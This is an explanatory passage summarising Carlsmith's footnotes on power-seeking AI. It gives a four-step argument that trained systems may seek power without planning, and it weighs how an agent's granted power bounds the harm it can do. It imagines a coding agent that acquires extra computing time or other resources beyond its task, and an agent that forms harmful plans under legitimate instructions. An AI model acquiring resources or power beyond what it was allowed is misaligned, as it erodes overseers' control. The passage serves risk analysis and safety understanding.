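Some harmful things also spread without any plan. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they have been actively optimised to copy themselves. He adds that they still lack the relevant intelligence and agency. A computer virus can be hard to remove because its author anticipated the usual defences, even if the program itself makes no predictions.

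Carlsmith notes that the power a system already has limits the harm it can do without seeking more. How reassuring this is depends on how much power people have given the system. A coding agent that maintains one company's invoices can do only limited damage with a bad edit. If the same agent maintained the control software for many countries' electricity grids, one mistake could be disastrous without any attempt to gain power, although the agent wouldn't resist when engineers restored the old code.

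There is also a way to argue for power-seeking without assuming that a system plans. Carlsmith sketches it in another footnote:

1. A system's behaviour brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to carry over to some new circumstance.
3. In the new circumstance, seeking power would help bring about that outcome.
4. We should therefore expect the system to seek power there.

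The argument depends mostly on the second step. If an agent learned to pass tests in thousands of repositories, including many where it had to obtain extra computing time, we might expect it to obtain other resources in an unfamiliar one. Carlsmith thinks this step is plausible for a system trained in a wide enough range of circumstances, but less plausible if training also discouraged any power-seeking that people could observe. He adds that a general ability to bring about an outcome may tend to require something like planning, which would make this version of the argument closer to his main one than it seems.

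Whether an agent plans still affects which precautions would work. A company worried about criminals can control who gives the agent instructions, but this does little to protect the company if the agent comes up with a harmful plan while following legitimate instructions.
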